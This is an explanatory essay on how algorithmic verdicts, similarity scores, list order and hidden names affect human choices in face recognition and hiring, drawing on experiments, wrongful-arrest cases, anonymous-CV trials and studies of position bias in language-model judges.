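Some systems give a verdict of match or no match, for example when an airport gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how such a verdict affects people who judge one pair of faces at a time. They gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs on paper, half showing the same person, and analysed the answers of the 343 who also judged two easy pairs of celebrities correctly.

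Some volunteers saw only pairs of faces, while others also saw a label on each pair that said "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another human. For each pair, half of the volunteers who saw labels got one label and the rest got the opposite, so the labels did not indicate the right answer.

| Label | Matching pairs accepted | Non-matching pairs accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
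|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. If H is the share of matching pairs that people accept and F is the share of non-matching pairs they accept, then:

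d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For pairs labelled "same person", z(0.72) is 0.58 and z(0.25) is −0.67. Sensitivity is therefore 1.25 and the criterion is 0.05, which agrees with the table apart from rounding. A lower criterion means people accept a match on less resemblance.

Howard and colleagues found that the labels changed how much resemblance people required before calling two faces a match. They found no clear sign that the labels made people worse at telling matches from non-matches. An earlier study by Fysh and Bindemann had suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces, which should make people worse at this. Whether people were told that the labels came from a human or a computer made almost no difference, although more people said they distrusted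 other humans (18%) than said they distrusted computers (8%).

The paper's abstract describes the effect as a full step on the seven-point answer scale, but that figure applies to the middle of the scale, where people are least sure. Averaged over all 12 pairs, answers under the two labels differed by only 0.39 of a step. Labels seem to have more influence when faces are harder to see, since *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found a larger effect for masked faces.

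The figures also give a rough estimate of what accurate labels would have done. If people respond to a label in the same way whether or not it is true, then with labels that were always right they would have accepted 72% of the matching pairs and rejected 83% of the others, for an accuracy of 77.5%. Accuracy would have been 70.5% with labels that were always wrong, and it was about 75.5% without labels. Labels that were always right would therefore have raised these volunteers' accuracy by only about two percentage points, although copying the labels would have given them 100%. But nobody had told them how accurate the computer was.

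### A score or a verdict from software that is always right

In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) asked Londoners to judge whether 160 pairs of faces matched. Only 16 pairs were mismatches, to reflect how few travellers use someone else's passport. The researchers told participants that about a tenth of the pairs were mismatches and that the software had been more than 99.9% accurate in similar tests. The software made no mistakes on these pairs.

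Participants judged each pair of faces on their own, then again with the software's actual output. In one experiment, 54 people saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 separating mismatches from matches. In the next, 56 people saw only the verdict, "match" or "mismatch".

The score and the verdict improved people's sensitivity by almost the same amount. No one reached 100% with either, because people often overruled the software when it was correct. They gave it less weight than its accuracy warranted, the opposite of automation bias. A questionnaire about trust in AI did not predict how much they benefited.

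The displays affected bias and confidence differently. People who saw only verdicts were readier to say "match", so they let through more mismatches, which are the more serious error at a border. Their confidence also rose by about the same amount whether the pair was easy or hard for the software. People who saw scores changed their confidence a lot when the score was far from 0.5 and little when it was close. For matching pairs, the correlation between the score and the change in confidence was 0.68 when people saw the score and about zero when they saw only the verdict.

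The verdict may not have created the bias towards "match". A third group of 111 people judged the pairs without any software, and they were about as ready to say "match" as the people who saw verdicts. The score may therefore have reduced a bias that came from seeing nine matches for every mismatch. Mueller and colleagues ran the experiments one after another and didn't assign people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

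The software behind both displays made no errors on these faces, so the results are a best case for showing its output. They still suggest that hiding the score but keeping the verdict could make decisions worse, because it would remove the only sign that a verdict was uncertain. Participants judged single pairs, whereas a score on a candidate list also singles out one person among several.

### Hiding the percentages on a list of fifty

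Researchers have also compared hiding and showing scores on a long list. SARI, the face-search system that Italian police use, always returns 50 candidates, ordered from most to least similar, with a percentage for each. Officers are sometimes told to ignore the percentages. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) copied this set-up with 180 untrained people. For each of ten faces, participants studied the face for five seconds and then looked for it in a list of 50. Half of the lists didn't contain the person.

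The percentages had no significant effect on correct or false identifications. The table gives the rate of false identifications in the lists without the right person:

| Layout | Percentages hidden | Percentages shown | Shown, with an instruction to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of faces | 31% | 30% | 22% |
| Four at a time | 39% | 41% | 46% |
| One at a time | 24% | 44% | 52% |

Across the three layouts, false identifications averaged 31% with the percentages hidden and 38% with them shown. The uncertainty range for the effect of showing them runs from roughly 3 points fewer false identifications to 17 points more, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that would matter to the police.

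Each cell contains only 20 people, and the differences between the rows could be due to chance (p = .080), even though the bottom row looks alarming. If the pattern is real, percentages do harm when people see one face at a time and have little else to compare it with, and telling them to ignore the numbers doesn't help. The layout had a clearer effect, with fewer false identifications in the grid (28%) than with four faces at a time (41%).

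The task also depended partly on memory, although participants could click on any candidate to see the original face beside it. The faces seem to have stayed in the software's order throughout, so hiding the percentages probably didn't hide the ranking.

### Longer lists, more mistakes

The effect of list length is better established than the effect of the score. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested inexperienced and experienced reviewers. In both groups, lists of 100 images led to more false identifications and fewer correct ones, and made reviewers slower and less confident. According to Argueta and colleagues, the experienced reviewers included Australian government face examiners, who worked with lists of 10, 50 and 100 images.

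Longer lists should produce some extra false identifications simply because they contain more wrong faces. If a reviewer had a 1% chance of accepting each wrong face, they would accept at least one in about 10% of lists of 10 and 63% of lists of 100. The real increase should be smaller, because faces further down the list resemble the probe less. Heyer and colleagues also found that reviewers reached their correct answers quickly and tended to guess when a search had failed, and a longer list gives them more faces to guess from.

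Shortening the list would help only if the software usually puts the true match near the top. An agency that shows its reviewers 10 faces instead of 100 still relies on the ranking, even if it hides the scores and shuffles the 10.

### Wrongful arrests

By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that involved a mistaken face match. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he hadn't committed, after a search that used a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Porcha Woodruff was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

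The accounts of these cases don't show that a displayed score or rank caused the mistake. The Federation of American Scientists blames software errors, poor images, arrests without corroborating evidence and suggestive remarks to witnesses.

The chosen candidate's rank is known in the case of Robert Williams, whom Michigan police wrongly arrested for theft. According to Argueta and colleagues, the search covered 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates, and the examiner picked the ninth rather than the top-ranked one. Ninth of 243 is still close to the top, so the ranking may have influenced where the examiner looked. The list was also more than twice as long as those that Heyer's reviewers had trouble with.

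In many of these cases, police put the face from the search into a photo lineup, and a witness picked it out. Argueta and colleagues tested this step with 104 students, who got to know a man's face and then looked for him among six photographs. In some lineups, the researchers replaced him with the most similar man software could find in a gallery. Students picked this lookalike in about 8% of lineups when the gallery held 500 images, 9% when it held 5,000 and 20% when it held 24,000.

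The students never saw a score or a rank, so hiding those from an examiner wouldn't protect a suspect at the lineup stage. Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who have used face recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup unless they also have other evidence against that person.

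## Do list order and hidden names change which job candidates are chosen?

Several applicants may suit the same job, whereas a face search has at most one right answer, so the display can influence hiring choices more. In the clearest test of order in hiring, reviewers rated an answer about a sixth of a star higher, on a five-star scale, when they read it first. People who chose from ranked lists also favoured the top half, partly because the better applicants were there. Hiding names has had mixed results. It may have helped women in American orchestras, but it made French firms less likely to interview minority applicants and slightly lowered women's chances in an Australian trial.

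### From applications to a shortlist

*Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025) reports that company job adverts often attract more than 200 applications. Many employers use an applicant tracking system, which stores the applications, compares them with the job description and usually lists the closest matches first. A recruiter goes through the list and picks a shortlist of a few people to interview or consider more closely.

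*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes recruiters at the Danish job site Jobindex, who search more than 180,000 CVs for people to approach. Since 2023, the site's software has offered them a list of recommended people before they start searching. They can shortlist from that list, add people they find themselves, or ignore the recommendations.

Recruiters interviewed for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) said that when they had more work than usual, they might spend less time on each job and overlook relevant candidates.

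### Choosing from the top half

Fabris and colleagues paid 142 people living in Europe to act as recruiters. Each person shortlisted applicants for ten jobs, such as driver, paediatric nurse and frontend developer. The researchers invented the applicants and asked other paid participants to rate how well each fitted the job, without seeing names, employers or universities. The researchers used these ratings to order the lists.

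They also varied the task and the screen, and counted how many of the shortlisted people came from the bottom half of the list:

| What varied | Share from the bottom half | Share from the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' fitness for the job | Varied widely: 18% | Similar: 31% |
| Full profiles | Behind a click: 22% | Already open: 27% |
| Number of applicants | Twenty: 23% | Ten: 26% |
| Number to shortlist | One: 23% | Three: 26% |
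| Told that an AI had selected the applicants | Yes: 24% | No: 25% |

If neither order nor fitness had mattered, the share would have been 50%. The 18% in the first row is poor evidence of a position effect, because in those jobs the people in the bottom half were worse on average. The 31% is more informative, because the researchers wrote those profiles to be about equally good. It probably still overstates the effect of order. The raters may have noticed small differences between the profiles that the people choosing also noticed, and nobody saw a fully shuffled list.

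The second row is easier to interpret because the applicants and their order were the same and only the screen differed. Opening the profiles in advance led people to choose applicants from further down the list. This surprised the researchers, because open profiles also required more scrolling. Even one click per applicant was apparently enough to discourage some people, which fits the examination model.

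The length of the shortlist had a small effect that may have little to do with bias. Someone who picks only one person will usually want the best, who tends to be near the top. Someone who picks three will usually also choose people further down, even if she reads every profile with equal care.

These participants were not professional recruiters. Fabris and colleagues cite earlier research showing that professional recruiters look further down ranked lists than ordinary searchers do, so the team also watched 12 people with recruitment experience think aloud while doing a shorter version of the task. Their experience ranged from a handful of hiring rounds to more than a thousand.

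Most of the 12 participants worked from the top of the list down. Some treated the first strong applicant as a reference and compared later ones with that person. The wine tasters seem to have done something similar, comparing each new glass with their current favourite. Four participants said that neither the ranking nor applicants' backgrounds would affect their choice. But when asked how recruiters in general would behave, five said that recruiters would look more closely at people at the top because time is short.

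Most also wrongly thought the list was ordered by years of experience or matching skills, when it was ordered by the overall fitness ratings. A recruiter who wants an experienced person and believes the list runs from most to least experienced might stop reading too early.

### Equal visibility without equal shortlisting

Some ranking algorithms try to be fair by giving each group of applicants equal visibility. Engineers estimate visibility from people's places in the list, with higher places counting for more. Fabris and colleagues tested whether this leads to equal shortlisting, using applicants with European and non-European backgrounds. They measured the difference as:

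relative gap = (share of Europeans shortlisted − share of non-Europeans shortlisted) ÷ the larger of the two shares

A gap of 0.12 means that non-European applicants were 12% less likely to be shortlisted. The researchers compared three list orders. One followed the fitness ratings, which gave the two groups nearly equal visibility. The other two each moved a different group towards the top, by roughly equal amounts.

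| Order of the list | Gap in all tests | Gap where choices clustered near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Europeans moved up | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| By fitness rating | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Non-Europeans moved up | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Moving Europeans up the list gave them a large advantage, but moving non-Europeans up only brought them level with Europeans. Where people chose from further down the list, the gap was 0.04 when Europeans were moved up and zero when non-Europeans were.

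Recruiters are more likely to read an application near the top of a list, but they still have to decide whether to shortlist the candidate. Suppose they read 90% of the applications near the top and 60% of those lower down, and shortlist 15% of the Europeans whose applications they read but only 10% of the non-Europeans. If Europeans are listed first, 13.5% of them are shortlisted, compared with 6% of non-Europeans. If non-Europeans are listed first, 9% of each group is shortlisted. If recruiters read the same share of applications from each group, non-Europeans would still be a third less likely to be shortlisted, because recruiters choose fewer of the non-Europeans whose applications they read.

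Fabris and colleagues attribute that difference to recruiters' assumptions about foreign applicants. Several interviewees worried about language, local regulations or relocation costs. The researchers also suggest that recruiters give less attention to candidates they expect to be weak prospects, and that a foreign background and a low position in the list both lower their expectations.

Results differed among non-European applicants, which complicates this explanation. Those whose only foreign feature was their name made the shortlist 18% of the time, about as often as Europeans (17%). Recent migrants, who also had foreign employers and universities and described their experience in less usual terms, made it 12% of the time. The researchers had meant the two groups to be equally qualified, but raters who couldn't see names or institutions still marked the recent migrants lower (3.04 out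 of 5, against 3.28). Some of the recent migrants' disadvantage therefore came from their wording, and hiding their names would not have removed that part.

### Going first, and following someone weak

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to policy, has published an experiment by its spin-out company Applied, which sells recruitment software. About 150 reviewers each rated 100 answers from one to five stars. The answers came from 80 real job applicants, who had responded to four work-related questions. Applied removed the names, grouped the answers by question and shuffled them separately for each reviewer.

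The average answer got 3.35 stars, but answers that a reviewer read first averaged 3.52. This advantage appeared at the start of every question, so reviewers' inexperience with the task doesn't fully explain it. Reviewers did become more consistent with practice, and by the last answer to the first question, their scores were about 17% closer to the average of all reviewers than at the start.

The examination model can't easily explain the advantage, because reviewers had to score every answer. Perhaps they started each question with a lenient standard and became stricter after reading some answers.

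The previous answer also affected the score. An average answer scored lower right after one of the ten best answers and higher right after one of the ten worst. The increase after a bad answer was larger than the decrease after a good one, and it extended to the next two or three answers. A recruiter who has just read a very weak application may therefore rate the next few too generously.

Applied says that the 0.17 stars gained by going first on a question equalled the gap between the top candidate and the 12th, who was borderline for an interview. That comparison overstates the effect a little. An applicant who goes first on only one of four questions gains about 0.04 stars in one reviewer's average, and averaging in other reviewers, who see different orders, reduces the gain further. An applicant would gain the full 0.17 if every reviewer read them first on every question, as might happen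 with a stack of applications in alphabetical order. The company also gives no margins of error for the effects of going first or following a weak answer. Its software shuffles answers, so it had a commercial interest in showing that order matters.

### Recommendation or order?

When hiring software recommends a candidate and lists her first, a recruiter who picks her may be responding to the recommendation, her place in the list or her application. Recent hiring studies have only partly separated these influences.

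The closest evidence on AI labels is in the last row of Fabris and colleagues' first table. Half of the participants read that an AI had chosen the listed applicants from 100, and the rest read nothing about the list's origin. Both groups saw the same order and made roughly the same choices. But the message was equally favorable to everyone on the list and did not say that the AI had ranked them. Several recruiters in the interviews assumed, without being told, that software had sorted the list, and the participants who read no message may have assumed so too. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a label such as "Recommended" beside one person's name.

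*Better Together* (2025) used a design better suited to measuring the effect of AI advice. Four technical jobs advertised on LinkedIn drew 4,323 applicants, of whom 1,108 completed an interview with an AI. The researchers randomly chose whose AI interview reports the recruiters would see. The hiring managers who later interviewed the shortlisted applicants saw only their CVs and didn't know whose reports the recruiters had seen. Their interviews give a check on whether the reports led to better shortlists, which an experiment with made-up scores can't provide.

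The report, however, contained information from a whole interview, which is much more than a score or a label. Each recruiter also saw applicants from only one of the two groups, so differences between recruiters could affect the comparison.

Jobindex's ordinary records are harder to interpret because its recruiters decide job by job whether to consult the recommendations, often based on the job's industry and how hard they expect it to be to fill. If shortlists made with the recommendations were better or worse than those made without them, the kind of job could be the reason.

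An experiment could separate the effects of the label and list position by varying them independently. One group of recruiters would see Adler at the top with the label, a second at the top without it, a third lower down with it, and a fourth lower down without it. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the label at the top of the list, and comparing the second and fourth would show the effect of position without the label. The four groups together would also show whether a label makes up for a low place by getting people to look there.

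### Musicians behind a screen

Recruiters may treat the same application differently when they know who sent it, and identifier blinding is meant to prevent this. In an American experiment that Fabris and colleagues cite, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with African-American-sounding names.

Orchestras provide the most famous evidence that hiding identity helps. From the 1970s, most leading American orchestras put a screen between auditioning musicians and the jury. Some also rolled out a carpet so that footsteps wouldn't give away the player's sex. None of the top five orchestras had more than 12% women until about 1980, and one conductor reportedly said that women shouldn't be in an orchestra.

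Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, collected audition records from eight orchestras. The sample covered 7,065 people in 588 audition rounds, from the late 1950s to 1995, as a summary of Goldin and Rouse's work explains. Many musicians auditioned more than once, so the researchers could compare how the same people did with and without a screen. This table gives the share who got through each round:

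| Round | Women, no screen | Women, screen | Men, no screen | Men, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, with no semifinal to follow | 19.3% | 28.6% | 22.5% | 20.2% |
| Semifinal | 56.8% | 38.5% | 29.5% | 36.8% |
| Final | 8.7% | 23.5% | 13.3% | 0% |

The screen seems to have helped women in the preliminary and final rounds and hurt them in the semifinals. The numbers are small. In the finals, women won 4 of 17 attempts with a screen and 2 of 23 without one.

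After adjusting for the year, the instrument and other differences between auditions, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen improved women's chances, relative to men's, by 11 percentage points in those preliminaries and 33 points in the finals. Their standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about −2 to 24 points and −2 to 69 points, both of which just include zero. The estimated effect on the chance of being hired from the whole audition was about one point, with a margin of error more than twice as large.

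The result depends on comparing the same musicians with and without a screen. When Goldin and Rouse compared all musicians instead, women did worse relative to men in those preliminaries when there was a screen. They suggest that screens encouraged less accomplished women to audition, but they couldn't show that this had happened.

Criticism came much later. According to The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed?* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman could not work out how Goldin and Rouse got their much-repeated figure of 50%. It probably comes from the first row of the table, since 28.6% is 48% more than 19.3%. The magazine Reason filed its article, *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra*, under "junk science". That is too harsh, because Goldin and Rouse warned in their abstract about large standard errors and a persistent effect in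 the opposite direction. But people who cite the 50% figure rarely mention these warnings.

*Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (Fang and O'Flaherty, 2020) reports that blind auditions also led orchestras to hire more Asian musicians. Blind auditions probably reduced discrimination, but these data can't show by how much.

Goldin and Rouse suggest that the semifinal result reflects a form of affirmative action. Juries that could see the players may have deliberately sent more women to the final, and a screen would have prevented this.

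### When reviewers already favour the group

A trial in the Australian public service found some evidence of this kind of favouritism. Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Going blind to see more clearly*, asked more than 2,100 public servants to choose five people from 16 CVs for an imaginary senior job. One group saw numbers instead of names. The other two groups saw names, but with the candidates' sexes swapped, so Gary Richards in one group was Wendy Richards in the other.

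A woman's name made a CV 2.9% more likely to be shortlisted than the same CV without a name, and a man's name made it 3.2% less likely. These effects were statistically significant but tiny. With five places for 16 people, the average chance of being shortlisted was 31%, so a woman's name added about one percentage point. Showing the names would add about one woman for every 14 shortlists.

The largest effect was for an Indigenous woman, whose CV was 22.2% more likely to make the shortlist when reviewers knew her background. That figure comes from a single CV, and none of the other differences for minority applicants was statistically significant. The reviewers also knew they were taking part in a study, which may have made them more careful to appear fair. Excluding the few who might have guessed the study's purpose did not change the result.

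Hiscox and colleagues conclude that hiding names could set back efforts to promote diversity. But hiding names removed a small bias against men, so someone who thinks the same CV should have the same chance whoever sent it could favour hiding them. The trial measures the effect of anonymity but can't show which aim an employer should have.

It also doesn't show that Australian employers in general favour minorities. An earlier study that Hiscox and colleagues mention sent fake CVs to employers advertising entry-level jobs and found discrimination against ethnic minorities. Anonymity removes whatever effect the name was having, so the same policy could help minority applicants for entry-level jobs and hurt those applying for senior ones.

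### When a name explains a gap

The French trial found a much larger effect, and it involved real jobs. A 2006 French law required anonymous applications, but the government never enforced it and had the policy tested instead. The trial is described in *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social policies. Staff at the public employment agency picked suitable applicants for each job. They then randomly sent the firm either ordinary CVs or CVs without names, addresses, photographs, ages and other personal details.

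Minority applicants were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview with ordinary CVs, and 13 points less likely with anonymous ones. The gap in job offers also widened, by 3.7 points. The Connexion's *Anonymous CVs don't work* reports that people of foreign origin or from deprived areas had a 1 in 10 chance of an interview with an ordinary CV and 1 in 22 with an anonymous one, while everyone else's chance rose from 1 in 8 to 1 in 6. Firms held the same number of interviews on average, so anonymity mainly changed who got them.

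Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), offer two explanations. One is that the firms that chose to take part were already more willing than others to interview minority applicants. The other is that these firms made allowances for weak points in minority applicants' CVs, such as periods without work.

Such allowances can be rational. Suppose that half of the applicants in each group would be good at the job. In the majority, 10% of the good workers and 40% of the poor ones have a gap in their work history. In the minority, discrimination and a lack of contacts make gaps more common, so 40% of the good workers and 60% of the poor ones have one. A majority applicant with a gap then has a 20% chance of being good at the job (10 ÷ 50), and a minority applicant with a gap has a 40% chance (40 ÷ 100).

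If one applicant in five belongs to the minority and the recruiter can't see who does, everyone with a gap has the same apparent chance:

(0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40) ÷ (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100) = 16 ÷ 60 ≈ 27%

Hiding the name makes the minority applicant with a gap look worse and the majority applicant with a gap look better. It makes no difference for applicants without a gap, because their chance is 60% in both groups in this example. Minority applicants lose out even though the recruiter isn't prejudiced, because they are twice as likely to have a gap. A screen at an audition carries less of this risk because the jury can still hear how well the person plays.

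The French government abandoned the policy in 2015. The trial was a fair test of voluntary anonymity, but 38% of invited firms declined to take part. Those firms were already less likely to interview minority applicants, so compulsory anonymity might have helped there, but the trial did not test this.

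## When is following the AI's ranking the right decision?

In the French trial, hiding applicants' names may have hurt minorities by removing information that recruiters had been using sensibly. Scores can be useful information too. If a system is more accurate than the person checking it, that person will usually do better by following its ranking than by overruling it. This is the best argument against hiding scores. But a system that is accurate on average can still be poor at a particular kind of case, its ranking can depend on the order in which it received the options, and it may have been built to serve someone else's interests.

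### Is it a bias to follow good advice?

Collins was responding to *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), which describes people as "irrationally anchored" to AI decisions. In its two experiments, online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from a simple statistical model. The researchers told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose training examples on which it had that accuracy. In the main task of the first experiment, the model was right only 58% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its 36 predictions.

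In the second experiment, one group worked without the model. This group did better than the others on cases the model got wrong, which the researchers took as evidence that anchoring does harm. But the groups with the model did much better on cases it got right, and overall accuracy was about the same in every group. Collins points out that workers with the model could have avoided doing worse on the cases it got wrong only by ignoring it completely, which would have made little sense after they saw it get 85% of the examples right.

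Collins thinks the usual mistake is to move too little towards AI advice. He reanalysed data from a 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who chose to use a forecasting model could alter its forecasts. Their changes made no difference to accuracy in one group and reduced it in another. Collins also cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the person or the AI would have done alone, whichever was better. That finding fits his view when the AI is better, but when the person is better, it could equally mean that the person deferred too much.

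The reply to Collins is that people also move towards numbers that carry no information. The number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates about as strongly as an asking price shifted estate agents' valuations, or as falsified risk scores shifted ratings in the recidivism experiments. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed. But Collins accepts that someone who weighed numbers only by how informative they were would have ignored the wheel.

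The claims that people rely too much on AI and that they rely too little can both be right. If people adjust their choices by a similar amount whatever the source of the advice, they'll rely too much on a bad system and too little on an excellent one.

### Combining two opinions

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

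The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose the recruiter has to choose between Lis and Mensah, and each is equally likely to be the better accountant, which makes the starting odds 1 to 1. The system picks the better of two applicants 80% of the time, so its choice of Lis has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The recruiter is right 70% of the time, so her choice has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33. Suppose too that their errors are independent, meaning she is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong than when it is right.

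If both choose Lis, the odds in his favour are 4 × 2.33 = 9.33 to 1, a probability of 90%. If the system chooses Lis and she chooses Mensah, the odds are 4 ÷ 2.33 = 1.71 to 1 in favour of Lis, or 63%. Over 100 such decisions, the results would look like this:

| | Recruiter right | Recruiter wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 56 | 24 |
| System wrong | 14 | 6 |

The recruiter and the system agree in 62 of 100 cases and are right in 56 of those. They disagree in the other 38, and the system is right in 24 of those. The recruiter gets 80 cases right if she always follows the system and 70 if she always follows her own view. Because the system is right more often than she is when they disagree, her opinion alone can't improve on the accuracy of always following the system.

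Her opinion does show which cases need more work. If the employer can set a work test that identifies the better applicant 85% of the time, using it to settle the 38 disagreements would raise the total from 80 correct decisions to about 88. Using it on 38 cases picked at random would raise it to only about 82.

A recruiter who copies the system's choice destroys this signal. When she judges for herself, her disagreements include 14 of the system's 20 errors. If she follows the system in half of the cases where she would have disagreed, her remaining disagreements include only seven. If she always follows it, they include none, and anyone who reads the records will mistake the system's opinion for two opinions that agree.

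The example also treats all her judgements as equally reliable. Suppose instead that she is right 95% of the time in the two-fifths of cases where she feels sure, and 53% of the time in the rest. Her average is still 70%, but when she feels sure, her ratio of 19 outweighs the system's 4. If she overruled the system in those cases and followed it in the others, she would get 86% right. So a person who is less accurate than a system on average can still improve on it if she knows when she is likely to be right. A score that changes her confidence would make it harder for her to know this.

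### When both make the same mistake

The recruiter and the system read the same applications, so their errors probably aren't independent. A famous employer on a CV might impress both of them. The next table keeps their accuracy at 70% and 80% but changes how often they are wrong together:

| Per 100 decisions | Independent errors | Some shared errors | Recruiter shares all the system's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
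| Both wrong | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| They agree | 62 | 78 | 90 |
| Right when they agree | 90% | 82% | 78% |
| System right when they disagree | 63% | 73% | 100% |
| System errors that show up as disagreements | 14 | 6 | 0 |

The more errors the recruiter and the system share, the more often they agree, and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. In the last column, the system is right slightly less often when the recruiter agrees with it than its overall average of 80%, because all of its errors fall in those cases. When she disagrees with it, she is always wrong.

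If recruiters agree with the software 90% of the time, their employer can't tell from that figure alone whether both judge candidates well, both make the same mistakes, or the recruiters are copying the software. The employer would need some cases with known answers to find out.

### What the recruiter needs to know about a score

The likelihood ratio of 4 came from knowing that the system was right 80% of the time. A score such as 88 doesn't show how often the system is right unless the scores are calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80% of the cases marked 80% are correct. A system can rank applicants well without being calibrated. Halving every score on the recruiter's screen would change Adler's 91 to 45.5 but leave the order the same. To use the scores as evidence, someone has to compare them with results, as the FBI Laboratory did for the gap between the top two fingerprint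 candidates.

A model's accuracy can also vary widely between kinds of case, which an average doesn't show. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges that read two draft answers and pick the better one. On one set of questions, two of the models scored almost the same, with Llama 3.3 70B picking the answer people preferred 84% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. On a harder set, where one answer was objectively correct, Llama picked it 66% of the time and Gemini 96%.

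The first set of figures also leaves out pairs that people had called a tie, although reviewers most want help with close calls. Lis and Mensah are one point apart. If the system is right only 55% of the time when the gap is that small, its ratio is 1.22, well below the recruiter's 2.33, and she should follow her own judgement even though the system is more accurate than she is on average.

She also needs to know which evidence the score already includes. If it includes Lis's accounting qualification, she shouldn't count that again as a separate reason to believe the score, but she should add anything she learned from phoning a former employer if the system has no record of the call. In the second experiment in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, the workers could see three facts that the model was trained without, including how many hours each student studied. According to Collins, the workers did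 as well as the model despite sometimes overruling it, so some of those decisions to overrule it must have been good. However, they didn't do better than both the model and people working alone.

### AI rankings that depend on input order

A language model that ranks applicants has to receive them in some order, and that order can change who wins. Norman and colleagues gave 17 of their judges each pair of answers in both orders and counted how often the verdict changed:

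| Judge | Human-preference set | Correct-answer set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Average of all 17 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

When one answer is correct, a changed verdict means the judge was wrong in at least one of the two orders. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict in 38% of comparisons, so at least 19% of its verdicts across both orders were wrong.

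Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal that the order affects the verdict. Qwen 3 8B's verdicts depended on the order, yet they were almost identical when the researchers repeated the test. However, the researchers switched off or limited the step-by-step reasoning that several of these models normally do, so the rates could be different in ordinary use.

Smaller models can be much less consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts in 25% to 76% of cases for three small models tested on 1,120 pairs of answers.

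The direction of the effect also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a set of text summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 pairs. In 794 of them it chose whichever text came second, and in only one did it choose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 142 pairs and had a much weaker preference for the second text. But in Norman and colleagues' tests, Haiku had only a small overall preference for one position, so a firm can't rely on a bias figure measured on a different task.

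Order can still affect an AI's scores when it scores applicants one at a time. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models one text at a time and a list of descriptions for scores from 1 to 5, then changed the order of the descriptions. For each question, they compared which of four answers scored highest under the usual order with which scored highest when they averaged the scores over ten orders. The winner changed for 15% to 41% of questions, depending on the model and the data. Some of these changes may be less serious than they sound, because whole-number scores often tie, and averaging would break the ties.

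If two applicants in a pairwise comparison are equally good, it does little harm for a model to pick the first. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, tested whether order can also make a model choose the option it otherwise prefers less. In their example, two options are worth 5 and 5.1 to the model, and coming first adds 0.2. The option worth 5 therefore wins when it is listed first.

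The researchers asked three older models to choose between CVs and between wall colours. With randomness at its minimum, the models chose colours almost entirely by position. When the researchers raised the randomness and repeated the question many times, a real preference appeared in eight of 12 pairs of colours. In those pairs the order had overridden a preference, which is worse than breaking a tie. With CVs, the models tended to favour the first of two strong candidates and the second of two weak ones.

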